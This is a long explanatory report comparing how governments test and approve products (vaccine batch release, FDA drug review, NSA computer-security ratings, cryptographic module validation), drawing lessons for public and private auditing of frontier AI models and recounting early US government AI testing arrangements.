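A trial shows that a properly made vaccine works, but Cutter's vaccine harmed people because some batches were different. Vaccines vary more than simple chemical drugs because many come from living cells or microbes, and the results of tests on them vary too. One bad batch can also reach hundreds of thousands of healthy people. Many countries therefore require a regulator to clear each batch before the manufacturer can sell it, a step called lot release or batch release.

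The FDA's *Lot Release* describes the American procedure. For each batch, the manufacturer sends the FDA its test results and usually some samples. FDA scientists check the results against the limits the agency set when it licensed the vaccine, and may repeat some of the tests. The manufacturer cannot distribute the batch until the FDA clears it. The agency aims to finish within 30 business days but has no legal deadline.

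According to *CBER's Lot Release System*, a presentation by the FDA's centre for vaccines and blood products, the FDA tests some batches and checks only the paperwork for the rest. Its scientists draw up a testing plan for each product based on the product's risks, their own expertise and the resources available. A manufacturer with a long record of good batches can ask to stop waiting for clearance, though it must still send in samples and results from time to time. In 1995 the FDA exempted a whole class of well-understood biotechnology drugs. It can also reverse an exemption, as it did when one manufacturer had trouble controlling the moisture in its product.

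European governments do more of the testing themselves. EU law allows member states to require a laboratory test of each vaccine batch, according to *Human Biologicals (OCABR)* from the EDQM, the European body that coordinates the laboratories. Most member states do require one. A state laboratory independent of the manufacturer repeats a few of the most informative tests and checks the results of the rest. Other member states must accept its certificate, so a manufacturer does not need a separate test in each country.

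*Independent control of COVID-19 vaccines by EU Official Control Authority Batch Release* (Milne, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) gives the laboratories' own account of the system. The laboratories have 60 days by law to test a batch, but they usually finish within one to seven working days of receiving the manufacturer's complete results, because they start their own tests at the same time as the manufacturer. For the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines, they checked the vaccine's appearance, identity and potency, and whether the mRNA was intact.

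The laboratories rejected a small number of batches. In one early COVID-19 batch, a state laboratory found that some vials were weaker than the approved limit. Regulators rejected part of the batch, and the manufacturer improved its test. Regulators would probably have missed the problem if they had checked only the paperwork, because the manufacturer's test had not detected it.

A country without the equipment to test vaccines can choose a lighter check. Rose, Stickings and colleagues (2021), in *National control laboratory independent lot testing of COVID-19 vaccines*, list three options: testing samples and reviewing the manufacturer's data, reviewing the data only, or relying on another country's certificate. Britain's state laboratory, where they work, tested samples of the COVID-19 vaccines. They argue that independent tests can reassure people nervous about a new vaccine, but give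 no evidence of how large this effect is.

### The cost of a second test

Batch testing requires a permanent scientific staff. Britain's laboratory, NIBSC, has had about 300 scientists, although they also do research and prepare reference materials for other laboratories. The FDA cleared 5,793 batches in fiscal year 2008. Reviewers typically check six to ten kinds of test for each batch, which implies roughly 35,000 to 58,000 sets of results that year. In 2021 eleven European laboratories released more than 5,000 batches of vaccine.

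A laboratory also needs time to learn the manufacturer's methods and show that it gets reliable results with them. Milne and her colleagues say this normally takes 12 to 18 months. During the pandemic, laboratories shortened it to a few months, and in one case to four weeks, by starting before regulators had approved the vaccines. They risked preparing for products that would fail.

Some tests are too slow to run on every batch. After a Chinese manufacturer, Changsheng, sold substandard vaccines, many people asked why the state had not tested every batch for efficacy. According to *Reforms in China's Vaccine Administration*, a senior scientist at the state laboratory replied that the vaccines would expire before the tests were finished. Newer tests on cells or chemicals may take a few hours to a week, while a test on animals can take around 60 days.

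The main evidence against testing medicines again on import comes from a 2015 survey in Pharmaceutical Technology, whose authors worked for drug companies. Six companies reported 18,616 such tests in a year, and only one led to the rejection of a batch. Each test cost about €2,950 on average, or roughly €55 million in total. The tests also delayed supplies by about four weeks on average.

This is a good argument against having many countries test the same batch. It is a much weaker argument against the first independent test, because the manufacturers had already tested and released these medicines, and some of the repeat tests took place in the companies' own laboratories. The survey also could not measure how much more careful manufacturers are when they know somebody else will check. The European and American practice of testing new or variable products more often than familiar ones seems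 a sensible response to these costs.

### Approving a bad drug or delaying a good one

An agency that approves drugs can err by approving a drug that does more harm than good, or by delaying or refusing one that would have helped. Stricter standards make the first mistake less likely and the second more likely.

The painkiller Vioxx is an example of the first. The FDA approved it in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Heart attacks are common anyway, so doctors could not easily tell which ones the drug had caused.

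Evidence of the second mistake is less direct. The economist Sam Peltzman studied the effect of the 1962 law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). American companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used data from before 1962 to predict how many drugs would have appeared without the law, and attributed nearly the whole drop to it. He also checked whether the law had kept useless drugs off the market. If doctors had been discovering that many of the older drugs didn't work, sales of those drugs should have fallen after launch, but he found little sign of this. He concluded that the law cost patients as much as a 5% to 10% tax on prescription drugs would.

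Critics pointed out that new drugs were becoming scarcer in other countries too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which tightened its rules less during the 1960s. Over that decade, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If Britain shows what would have happened anyway, the law roughly doubled the cost of developing a drug but accounted for only about half of the American decline.

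Peltzman's test for useless drugs also assumed that doctors could spot them. The 1962 law required the FDA to review the effectiveness of drugs it had approved since 1938, and by 1984 it had judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing many of them for years. Some of the drugs that disappeared after 1962 were therefore no loss, but we cannot tell how many from a count of new drugs.

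Officials have more to fear from approving a bad drug than from delaying a good one, because people who die waiting for a good drug rarely know that it exists. AIDS patients in the late 1980s were an exception. They knew which experimental drugs they were waiting for, and they protested until the FDA gave them earlier access.

### Deadlines and user fees

Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 to speed up the FDA's drug reviews. Companies now pay a fee with most applications, about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2026 for one with clinical data. In return, the FDA agrees to decide on 90% of standard applications within ten months of accepting them for review, and 90% of urgent ones within six months. The fees paid for hundreds of extra reviewers. Reviews became faster, though GAO found that they had begun to do so before the act. Drugs submitted in 1987 took an average of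 33 months to win approval, and those submitted in 1992 took 19.

A deadline may push officials into approving a drug before they have resolved their doubts. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals clustered in the two months before the deadline. The odds that a company would later withdraw a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in those two months as for similar drugs approved at other times. This estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 1.3 to 27.8, because companies withdraw so few drugs.

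FDA staff disputed the result. Reviewers may also spend longest on the drugs that worry them most, in which case risky drugs would reach the deadline more often even if nobody rushed. But Carpenter and other colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger study in 2012, so the concern is reasonable.

Faster reviews can still prevent more deaths than they cause. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access under the user-fee law had saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that patients had lost at most about 56,000 to drugs that companies later withdrew. The study leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the law did more good than harm.

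The fees have also led to accusations of regulatory capture, since they now cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of the FDA's work on human drugs. A company pays the same amount whether the FDA approves or rejects its drug, so the agency loses no fee income by rejecting one. The pressure is less direct, and comes when the FDA negotiates its targets with the industry every five years, before Congress renews the fees. Those talks could be harder for an agency that had displeased the industry.

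Critics often cite the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm. In November 2020 none of the FDA's 11 outside advisers agreed that the evidence showed it worked, but the agency approved it in June 2021. A congressional investigation later criticised how closely FDA staff had worked with the manufacturer, Biogen. Patients' groups had also campaigned hard for approval, so the industry was not the only source of pressure.

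### The FDA in 2025 and 2026

In spring 2025 the Trump administration cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA, nearly a fifth of its staff. The administration said it would spare drug reviewers and inspectors, but it cut many staff who supported their work. Peter Marks, the head of the FDA's vaccine centre, resigned under pressure in March and accused the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., of wanting him to endorse misinformation about vaccines.

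In June 2025 the FDA also announced a much faster route, promising vouchers for a decision within one to two months on drugs that served national priorities. Its leaders choose the recipients, which gives them more room for favouritism than a deadline that applies to everybody. In November the FDA awarded vouchers for obesity drugs from Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk on the day both companies announced a deal with the White House to lower prices. The deal may have helped patients, but it was irrelevant to whether the drugs were safe.

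In February 2026 the leaders of the US Food and Drug Administration said they would normally ask for one major trial of a new drug instead of two. The law had allowed this since 1997, provided other evidence supported the result. One large trial can be more reliable than two small ones, but a second trial guards against a chance result or a hidden flaw in the first.

The same month, however, the vaccine centre refused to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, objecting that the trial had not compared it with the best vaccine available for older people. Moderna replied that the FDA had earlier accepted the trial's design. About a week later, the agency agreed to review the vaccine after Moderna promised a further study in older people.

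## Computer-security products: when the US government tested commercial software itself

Unlike a batch of vaccine in a state laboratory, software often changes during testing, because its maker can release a new version before the testers have finished with the old one. The US government ran into this problem in the 1980s and 1990s, when its own staff tested commercial computer systems for security.

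### Rating commercial computers

By 1970 the US Air Force wanted to keep secret files on large computers that people without security clearances also used. Government experts warned that no existing system could reliably keep those people away from the files. The Defense Department at first paid contractors to build secure systems, but in the late 1970s it decided that computer companies would build security into their ordinary products and the government would judge the results.

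The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that by 2026 also had a role in classifying AI models, took on this work and opened a computer security centre in 1981. In 1983 the centre published its criteria, known as the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. In *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, Steven Lipner (2015) gives a participant's account. He reviewed the criteria before publication and later managed a project at the computer maker Digital that aimed for the highest rating.

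The table lists the classes and, from Lipner's figures, the number of evaluations the centre completed between 1984 and 1998. Some products count more than once because the centre rated several versions of them.

| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can keep others out of their files | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins and a record of what each user does | 32 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels on data, which the system enforces | 28 |
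| B2 | A formal security policy and checks for hidden ways to leak data | 6 |
| B3 | A security core small enough to analyse and test | 5 |
| A1 | The same features as B3, with mathematical proofs about the design | 4 |

In a C2 system, the owner of a file decides who may read it. That suits most businesses, but malicious code running under a cleared user's account could copy a secret file into one that anybody can open. Systems rated B1 or higher block that copy, no matter which user requests it.

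Higher classes also required stronger evidence that the features worked. For an A1 rating, the company had to prove that its design obeyed the security policy. The centre had hoped to require proofs about the finished code too, but with the tools of the time a specialist could verify only about two to six lines a day.

### How an evaluation worked

A company first had to show that military or intelligence agencies were likely to buy its product. *The Computer Security Evaluation Frequently Answered Questions*, a National Computer Security Center document that the NSA's evaluators wrote in the mid-1990s, describes the next steps. About five evaluators spent seven to ten days, usually at the company's offices, deciding whether the product and its documents were ready for full evaluation. In the full evaluation, they studied the design of the hardware and software, ran the company's tests and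 added their own. Senior evaluators reviewed the findings before the product went on a public list.

The government did not charge for the testing, but companies paid for their own preparation, which could mean months of writing documents and fixing the product. They took part mainly to sell to the government. A 1987 policy, promoted with the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Unlike the FDA, the NSA could not keep an unapproved product off the market, so its influence depended on what agencies bought.

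The evaluators expected a C2 or B1 evaluation to take about a year after the preliminary review, and advised companies to have that review about eight months before the product's release. So even on schedule, the rating would arrive about four months after the product went on sale. Evaluations for higher classes took longer. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist who worked on early secure systems, said that by the time a system had its rating, the company was three or four versions ahead.

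A rating also covered only the exact configuration the evaluators had examined. In 1996 the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to machines with no network connection and disabled floppy drives. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) had already pointed out that no computer had been rated with its network software, although many customers would connect theirs to a network.

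To keep ratings current, the NSA delegated some of the work to vendors, as the FAA did with Boeing. An employee of the vendor analysed each change to a rated product, and an NSA board decided whether the new version could keep the rating.

Companies and evaluators often disagreed about what the criteria meant. An early draft gave real systems as examples of each class, with IBM's RACF security software as a candidate for C2. The examples were later removed, and in 1984 RACF received only a C1. People involved at the time attributed the lower rating to RACF's failure to ensure that new files contained no data from deleted ones.

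Evaluators later demanded detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the Orange Book required little documentation at those levels. According to Lipner, companies paid people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the companies' own engineers. But he writes mostly from the companies' side, and the evaluators argued that they could not judge a system without understanding its design.

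### The secure systems that few people bought

The centre expected companies to start at C2 and move up as demand grew. But by 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or higher.

Digital began planning an A1 security core for its VAX computers in 1981. Its engineers kept the development machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, with no connection to the company's network. By late 1989 customers were trying the system, and its developers were confident it could earn an A1 rating.

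Digital cancelled the project in 1990. The VAX model it ran on had become slow and expensive compared with newer ones, the system could not connect to an Ethernet network, and many customers had moved from shared computers to individual workstations. Export controls would also have made it hard to sell, even to NATO allies. Lipner, who was responsible for the decision, judged that sales would not repay the cost of updating it. Evaluation was only part of the problem, since building such a system took most of a decade.

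The few systems that reached A1 also had problems. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first, sold fewer than 30 copies in its original version. Blacker, a set of devices to protect a military network, received its rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation. Agencies often asked for strong security but waived the requirement when they could buy something cheaper and newer. Low sales kept secure systems expensive, which reduced sales further. Commercial customers had little use for military secrecy labels, and in a Navy experiment, an email system built around them was almost unusable.

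Purchasing rules had more effect at the lower levels. The centre completed 30 evaluations in the nine years through 1992 and 17 in 1994 alone, most of them at C2 or B1. The government could get companies to make modest changes to products they already sold, but it bought too little to make companies redesign them.

### Handing the tests to private laboratories

The NSA did not evaluate foreign companies' products, and European governments developed their own criteria. American companies then often needed a second evaluation to sell to governments in Europe. In the 1990s the United States, Canada and several European countries wrote a joint standard, the Common Criteria, so they could accept each other's results.

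The United States also moved the testing from government to private laboratories. The NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, formed a partnership in 1997 to run the new programme, according to GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006). A company now chooses a laboratory and pays it to test the product. The government accredits the laboratory, checks its work and issues the certificate.

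This let the number of testers grow with demand, and companies could use one evaluation in many countries. By 2015, according to Lipner, 17 countries carried out evaluations and nine more accepted the results. But the government lost some of the detailed knowledge that comes from doing the tests, and laboratories gained a reason to please the companies that paid them, because a laboratory that finds too many problems may lose customers to a more lenient one.

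Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge University, made this criticism in his textbook *Security Engineering*. In 2008 he and two colleagues showed that two widely used, certified card terminals had flaws that let an attacker with basic skills collect card details and PINs. They partly blamed the incentives in the certification process, though government testers might have missed these flaws too.

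Private laboratories did not end the delays. In 2006 GAO found that the process took so long that agencies often could not find the products they needed on the approved list, according to Route Fifty's *GAO* (2006). Sometimes the list had only older versions, according to LinuxSecurity's *GAO security accreditation program a tough sell*. GAO also criticised the programme for having no evidence that evaluation made products more secure.

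Lipner is harsher. He writes that once independent researchers began publicising flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s, it became clear that evaluated products fared no better under attack than others. The comparison was uncontrolled, since widely used products attract more attackers and were also more likely to have a rating. Most rated systems were also in classes that promised only limited resistance to attack. Still, after two decades of evaluations, the programme should have been able to show some benefit.

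The participating governments eventually reached a similar conclusion and replaced broad studies of a product's design with narrower tests of particular features. In 2014 the American programme announced that evaluating whole operating systems did not improve security enough to justify the cost. Standard tests are faster and leave a laboratory less room to be lenient, but they are less likely to find a flaw that nobody anticipated.

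### The queue for cryptographic modules

The United States uses a similar arrangement for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data. Federal agencies have to buy validated modules. Private labs test the modules, and a small office run by NIST and its Canadian partner reviews the labs' reports and issues certificates that usually last five years.

Most of the delay is in the government's review. Lawlor (2025), in *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, a talk from a testing laboratory, estimated that a basic module took two to three months to test and then spent 13 to 15 months in the queue. The programme had about 15 people and was processing 236 modules. Queues were already long in 2013, when the wait was about ten months, according to SafeLogic's *The Post-Shutdown FIPS Validation Queue*.

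A company has to freeze a module's code before testing, so the validated version can be more than a year old when the certificate arrives. Some developers release the module without waiting for the certificate. Geomys, which maintains a module for the Go programming language, reported that a new version had shipped with Go 1.26 before the validation report had reached the government. Geomys was also still waiting for a separate certificate for the module's source of random numbers.

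In 2024 the office tried to shorten the queue by reviewing some modules less rigorously and giving them certificates valid for only two years. Two laboratories disagreed about the results. atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* called the queue much improved, while Lawlor said a year later that the measure had not significantly reduced waiting times.

The office then planned more focused reviews for some modules, such as basic software, and aimed to clear its queue by mid-2026. Companies were also under pressure to get new certificates, because the remaining ones under the previous standard expired that September.

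Records from 2026 suggest that the wait fell sharply. An Amazon module that joined the list in May 2025 waited 329 days for its review to begin, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, which tracks its progress. The review and corrections then took 48 days. A module from the security company Entrust joined in June 2026, and by late November the office had already reviewed it and was considering the laboratory's replies.

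NIST's *Modules In Process List* for 26 November 2026 had 181 modules, down from 236 in September 2025. Of the 173 it named, only 13 were waiting for review to begin, nine of them for less than a month. But a few others had been under review for more than three months, so some delay remained. If the focused reviews account for the improvement, it came partly from checking less.

NIST hopes automation will bring a more lasting solution. Celi, Calis and colleagues acknowledge in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* that reviews have struggled to keep pace with the number of modules and with faster software releases. They demonstrate a system in which laboratories submit evidence in a standard format that is easier to check. A status report (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal of letting organisations test their own products with automated tools and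 send the results straight to NIST. This could make routine checks much faster, but NIST would have to ensure companies could not manipulate the tests.

### What companies and agencies learned

Defenders of the Orange Book can argue that it gave companies and agencies a shared language for security. Before it, a buyer had no simple way to specify how secure a computer should be, and a company had little guidance about what to build. The National Research Council valued this shared language enough to recommend building on the C2 and B1 criteria, but it warned that a simple rating could mislead inexperienced buyers into thinking they had solved a complex problem. *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a practitioner's retrospective, describes the Orange Book's packages of requirements as well thought out but a poor fit for other kinds of product.

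Many C2 features, such as controls on who can open a file, are now common. Lipner grants that the programme encouraged companies to add them but leaves open whether they would have done so anyway. He thinks the programme did more harm than good, because it diverted researchers and companies into secrecy models, paperwork and features that customers did not use.

If the government had published the criteria and required agencies to follow them without testing every product itself, companies would have judged their own compliance. RACF's C1 rating shows that even an experienced company could expect a better result than its product received. Some companies advertised unrated products as "designed to meet" a particular class, and the NSA's evaluators warned that such claims often meant little.

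## What decides how far the state goes

The NSA's evaluators studied commercial software closely but could not stop its sale. The FDA rarely runs a drug trial, but no American company may sell a new drug without the agency's approval. The table compares what governments and companies do in the five cases, mainly in the United States.

| Case | What the state does | What firms or private assessors do | What led to the role | Who pays | Who can stop the activity | Main recorded failure |
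|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control | Directs aircraft and oversees its own work | Contractors staff about half the towers | Airlines had no authority over other traffic (1936); Grand Canyon collision (1956) | Mainly taxes on air travel | FAA | The FAA kept a helicopter route despite warnings; 67 people died (2025) |
| Aircraft approval | Approves designs, factories and finished aircraft | Manufacturers run the tests, and their staff make many findings for the FAA | Crashes scared off customers, and the industry asked for rules (1926) | Manufacturers for tests and delegated staff; taxpayers for the FAA | FAA | Boeing 737 MAX crashes; 346 people died (2018–19) |
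| Nuclear power | Licenses reactors and keeps inspectors on site | Companies analyse and run the plants; an industry body also inspects them | Secrecy about the bomb (1946); private reactors (1954) | Companies, largely through fees to the regulator | NRC | United States: late closure of Davis-Besse (2002). Japan: Fukushima (2011) |
| Medicines and vaccines | Judges trials, clears vaccine batches and tests some of them | Companies run the trials and test every batch | Deaths from contaminated or toxic products (1901, 1937) | Companies for trials and most of the FDA's drug work | FDA | Cutter's polio vaccine paralysed 164 people and killed 10 (1955) |
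| Computer security | Tested and rated products, then supervised private testers | Companies wrote the documents; private laboratories took over the testing (from 1997) | The military wanted to keep secrets on shared computers (1970s) | The government for its own tests; later, companies paid the laboratories | Nobody, though agencies could refuse to buy | Ratings came late, with no evidence that they made products more secure |

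### What made governments act

Deaths came before most of the state's powers over medicines, and fatal crashes also led to stronger aviation regulation. According to the FAA's history, a crash in 1931 killed the football coach Knute Rockne and prompted public calls for closer federal oversight. A crash in 1935 killed Senator Bronson Cutting. In 1938 Congress created an independent aviation authority, with a board to investigate accidents.

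But the federal government had entered aviation twelve years earlier, at the industry's request. It took over airport towers from local authorities for defence reasons, shortly before America entered the Second World War. It entered nuclear technology and computer security for the sake of secrecy. Accidents therefore explain the growth of the state's role better than its beginning. Computer security had no disaster comparable to the sulfanilamide deaths, which may be one reason the NSA never gained the power to stop a sale.

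In *New rules?*, Davies and Smakman (2024) found that British regulators of medicines, finance and carbon emissions also gained their powers gradually as harm grew. They argue that governments can still set up AI regulators before a disaster and adjust their powers later. Nuclear power is a precedent, since the US Congress required licences for private reactors before any were running. But officials who regulate this early have to guess which accidents to prepare for, and at Three Mile Island they had prepared for the wrong ones.

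### A study of nine regimes

Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes to explain why governments do more in some industries than in others. They counted tests and inspections as audits, as well as checks on paperwork. Eight of the regimes are American and cover aircraft certification, medical software, radio equipment, company accounts, credit ratings, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth covers large online platforms in the EU.

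The researchers scored each industry on four factors that they together called criticality, using a rough measure for each:

- Harm to outsiders: the likelihood and severity of a related disaster in Britain's National Risk Register.
- Uncertainty about the risk: the length of the relevant international standards, and the share of them still in development.
- Cost of checking a firm's claims: how invasive the tests are, from a check on paper to a trial in real use.
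- Sensitivity of the information: how tightly the government restricts access to details of the product.

They also scored how far a few firms dominate the market, how specialised the auditors' skills are (judged by salaries) and how much public attention there is (judged by news searches). They gave each factor one point for low, two for medium or three for high. Nuclear cybersecurity had the highest average, 2.66, followed by aviation at 2.43, medical software at 2.29 and online platforms at 2. Radio equipment and accounting came last at 1.43.

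The researchers separately ranked the regimes by how much of the work public bodies do, and the same four industries ranked highest, in the same order. Where criticality is high, the government has more reason to want an auditor who doesn't depend on the firm. Where a few firms dominate, it also has fewer products to check. The FAA temporarily lost that advantage after Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, when hundreds of would-be airlines applied for certificates and took up most of its inspectors' attention.

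The difference is clearest between aircraft and radio equipment. In aviation, public officials help design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. Checking an aircraft requires test flights, and export controls restrict some of the technical details. Radio devices are far more numerous and varied, laboratories can test them without long trials, and a faulty one usually does little harm. Private assessors therefore collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies check the assessors. The researchers estimate that about 1,820 federal employees work on aviation audits and about eight on radio equipment.

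Aviation ranks high, but its regulators delegate a great deal to manufacturers. Brundage and colleagues report that Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts for the 737 MAX.

### How much the study can prove

The study covers only nine cases, and the same researchers scored both the industries and the governments' involvement. They concede that their cut-offs between low, medium and high are somewhat arbitrary, and they applied them unevenly. Radio equipment falls in their medium band for market concentration, but they scored it low. They also described information about radio devices as less sensitive in the main text but scored it high in the appendix. Correcting either score would still leave radio equipment near the bottom.

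A more serious problem is that two of the measures partly reflect what the government already does. The researchers judged the cost of checking by the tests that regulators require, and the sensitivity of information by the government's restrictions on it. An industry under close public control will tend to score high on both, however dangerous it is, so some of the match between criticality and public involvement comes from how criticality was measured.

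The study also did not measure whether any of the audits worked. It assumes that an audit is more likely to succeed when the auditor's strengths suit the job. The NSA's evaluations are a reason not to rely on that assumption. The information was sensitive and the checking was expensive, so by the study's reasoning a public tester would suit the job better, and the government did do the testing. Yet after two decades it had little evidence that the ratings had made computers more secure.

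Stein and colleagues' cases also overlap only partly with the five here. Their nuclear case concerns cybersecurity rather than reactor accidents, and their life-sciences case concerns medical devices rather than drugs. They did not study air traffic control, where the need for a single coordinator matters more than the difficulty of an audit.

### Operation and approval fail in different ways

A regulator that approves products may never see the most important evidence. Boeing did not share a troubling simulator result with the FAA, and Cutter did not have to report its failed batches of vaccine. A government that runs the system itself usually has this evidence but may have reasons to ignore it.

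Before the collision near Washington, the FAA had records of more than 15,200 cases since 2021 of aircraft coming close to each other near Reagan National. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB* cited an investigator who said managers often discouraged reports because the reports made the facility look bad. Homendy (2026) told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the tower's procedures and training documents did not explain when a controller with too much traffic should ask for relief.

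The Soviet state owned the Chernobyl reactor, which exploded in 1986. Brundage and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency's finding that the causes included a flawed design and many violations of the operating rules. Public ownership removed the profit motive but did not ensure that staff followed the rules.

Approval and public operation have different weaknesses and need different remedies. Approval works better if firms must disclose what they know and someone else repeats the crucial tests. Public operation needs an outside body that can order changes, a power the NTSB lacks. If a government took over a dangerous system because it distrusted the company's evidence, someone else would still need to check the government's evidence.

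A regulator can also have conflicting duties without operating anything. The 1926 aviation law required the Commerce Department to foster air commerce as well as enforce safety rules, much as Congress later told the Atomic Energy Commission to promote reactors. In Britain, the Civil Aviation Authority is responsible for passengers' choice and value for money as well as their safety, while the Office for Nuclear Regulation concentrates on safety and security, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023).

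Davies and Smakman, in a report from the same institute, argue that duties to promote innovation or growth can weaken safety work without much benefit to the public. Their evidence comes from interviews, workshops and earlier studies, so it can identify the conflict but not measure how much harm it does. A regulator with no duty to consider benefits can make the opposite mistake and block them for little gain in safety. Critics of the NRC blame this for years without new reactors.

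### Independence against expertise

The people who understand a product best usually work for the company that makes it. Stein and colleagues compare four possible auditors. A public body has legal access and no client to please, but it hires slowly. Private auditors appointed by the government have specialist skills, though they may hope for other work from the firm. Auditors chosen by the firm can expand quickly but have a reason to be lenient. The firm's own staff have the best access but are the least independent.

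A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives unusually direct evidence on this choice. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues instead assigned auditors at random to about half the factories in the study, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. The auditors still worked for private firms, so auditors can be independent without being civil servants. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it cannot show how much the rechecking alone achieved.

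It also suggests that a firm's power to choose its auditor may matter more than the fees it pays. A drug company pays fees to the FDA but cannot take its application to a more lenient agency, whereas a software company could take its product to another laboratory.

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most AI auditing. They conclude from the 737 MAX that auditors must be independent of the developer and that officials who don't understand a technology will approve whatever the company submits. Stein and colleagues are more optimistic about governments, noting that public bodies in many industries have built up the expertise they needed despite competition for staff. Both papers and *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) favor a mixture of public and private work. They differ mainly over who should carry out the most sensitive tests.

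### Dividing the work in three steps

Stein and colleagues propose a method for deciding who should do each audit. Governments can use it to decide separately who designs the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges that evidence.

1. Ask how critical the audit is. If the danger is serious or poorly understood, the checks are costly or the information is sensitive, a public body or an auditor it appoints should do the work. A firm should choose its own auditor only where people understand the risks well and the tests are standard.
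2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. A large number of routine audits favours private auditors.
3. Choose the kind of auditor whose strengths fit those answers.

For frontier AI, they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in tests that concern critical risks, such as those to national security, that use sensitive information, or that need grey-box or white-box access. The testing team could include outside experts and senior staff from the developer. Private auditors under public supervision could review how companies manage risk, carry out most security audits and run standard black-box tests.

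They also advise governments to guarantee access by law, require security clearances for the most sensitive work, and fund audits through both taxes and industry fees. They think public institutes should test some models themselves, partly to learn. In several of the industries they studied, regulators with long access to firms' information learned enough to write standard guidelines, and private auditors could then take over some of the work. The FDA similarly stopped checking every batch of some biotechnology drugs once it understood them well.

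### How many people it would take

Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU could need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI. They based this partly on the ratio of auditors to revenue in other industries. Aviation had about 29 public auditors per billion dollars of revenue. At that ratio, an AI industry with revenue of $25 billion, their figure for the United States in 2024, would need about 720, and they give a range of 600 to 900. The ratio for medical devices gives 100 to 200. The ratio for nuclear cybersecurity gives 1,250 to 2,000, but it is based on a team of about 40 in a very small market.

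The method is crude. Where an agency did not say how many people worked on audits, the researchers often divided its staff evenly among its tasks. They also acknowledge that revenue is a poor guide to how many models need testing. If AI revenue rose to $100 billion, the aviation ratio would give about 2,900 auditors even if companies released no more models than before.

The researchers also collected staffing estimates from 11 specialists at AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits. A set of standard benchmarks might take one to three people a week to run. If the risks proved critical, four more demanding kinds of evaluation, such as attempts by weapons experts to draw out dangerous knowledge, might each take 10 to 100 people working for a month. A body that tested ten models a year would need about 33 to 333 full-time staff for those four alone. By comparison, Brundage and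 colleagues put the UK AI Security Institute's technical staff at more than 100 and describe CAISI as having substantially fewer resources.

### What a good safety record can show

A government cannot work out from a good safety record how many of these people it needs. Brundage and colleagues credit the safety of commercial flying to a combination of protections, including approval of new designs, flight tests, compulsory accident reports and government research. Airlines also have their own reason to be careful, because passengers avoid dangerous ones. All of these have operated at once for decades, so nobody can tell from the low number of crashes how much any one of them contributes.

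Evidence about a particular check is more useful. A European state laboratory found weak vials that the manufacturer's own test had missed, which clearly showed the benefit of a second test. In an FAA trial at Boeing, two sets of inspectors worked alternating weeks, so they could be compared under similar conditions. Such comparisons work only for faults that appear quickly and fairly often.

Regulators could have a second team repeat a random sample of checks, as in Gujarat, to learn how many faults the original inspectors missed. They would not have to wait for an accident to find out, but both teams could still overlook a danger that neither had thought to test for.

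## The United States: from voluntary model tests to government say over releases

The federal government began testing frontier AI models much as the NSA had once tested commercial computers, without the power to keep them off the market. It went much further in June 2026, when the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw two new models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of its new models at the government's request. Yet no statute required a licence to release an AI model, and the executive order President Trump signed on 2 June disclaimed any authority to create such a requirement.

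### From a safety institute to CAISI

The first testing agreements date from 29 August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The Biden administration had set up the institute inside NIST, the Commerce Department agency that also helps certify encryption products. The institute planned to study the models' capabilities and risks and, with its British counterpart, suggest safety improvements.

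Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025. The institute survived, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that national security had been used as a cover for "censorship and regulations". CAISI would focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also look for hidden backdoors in foreign AI systems and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

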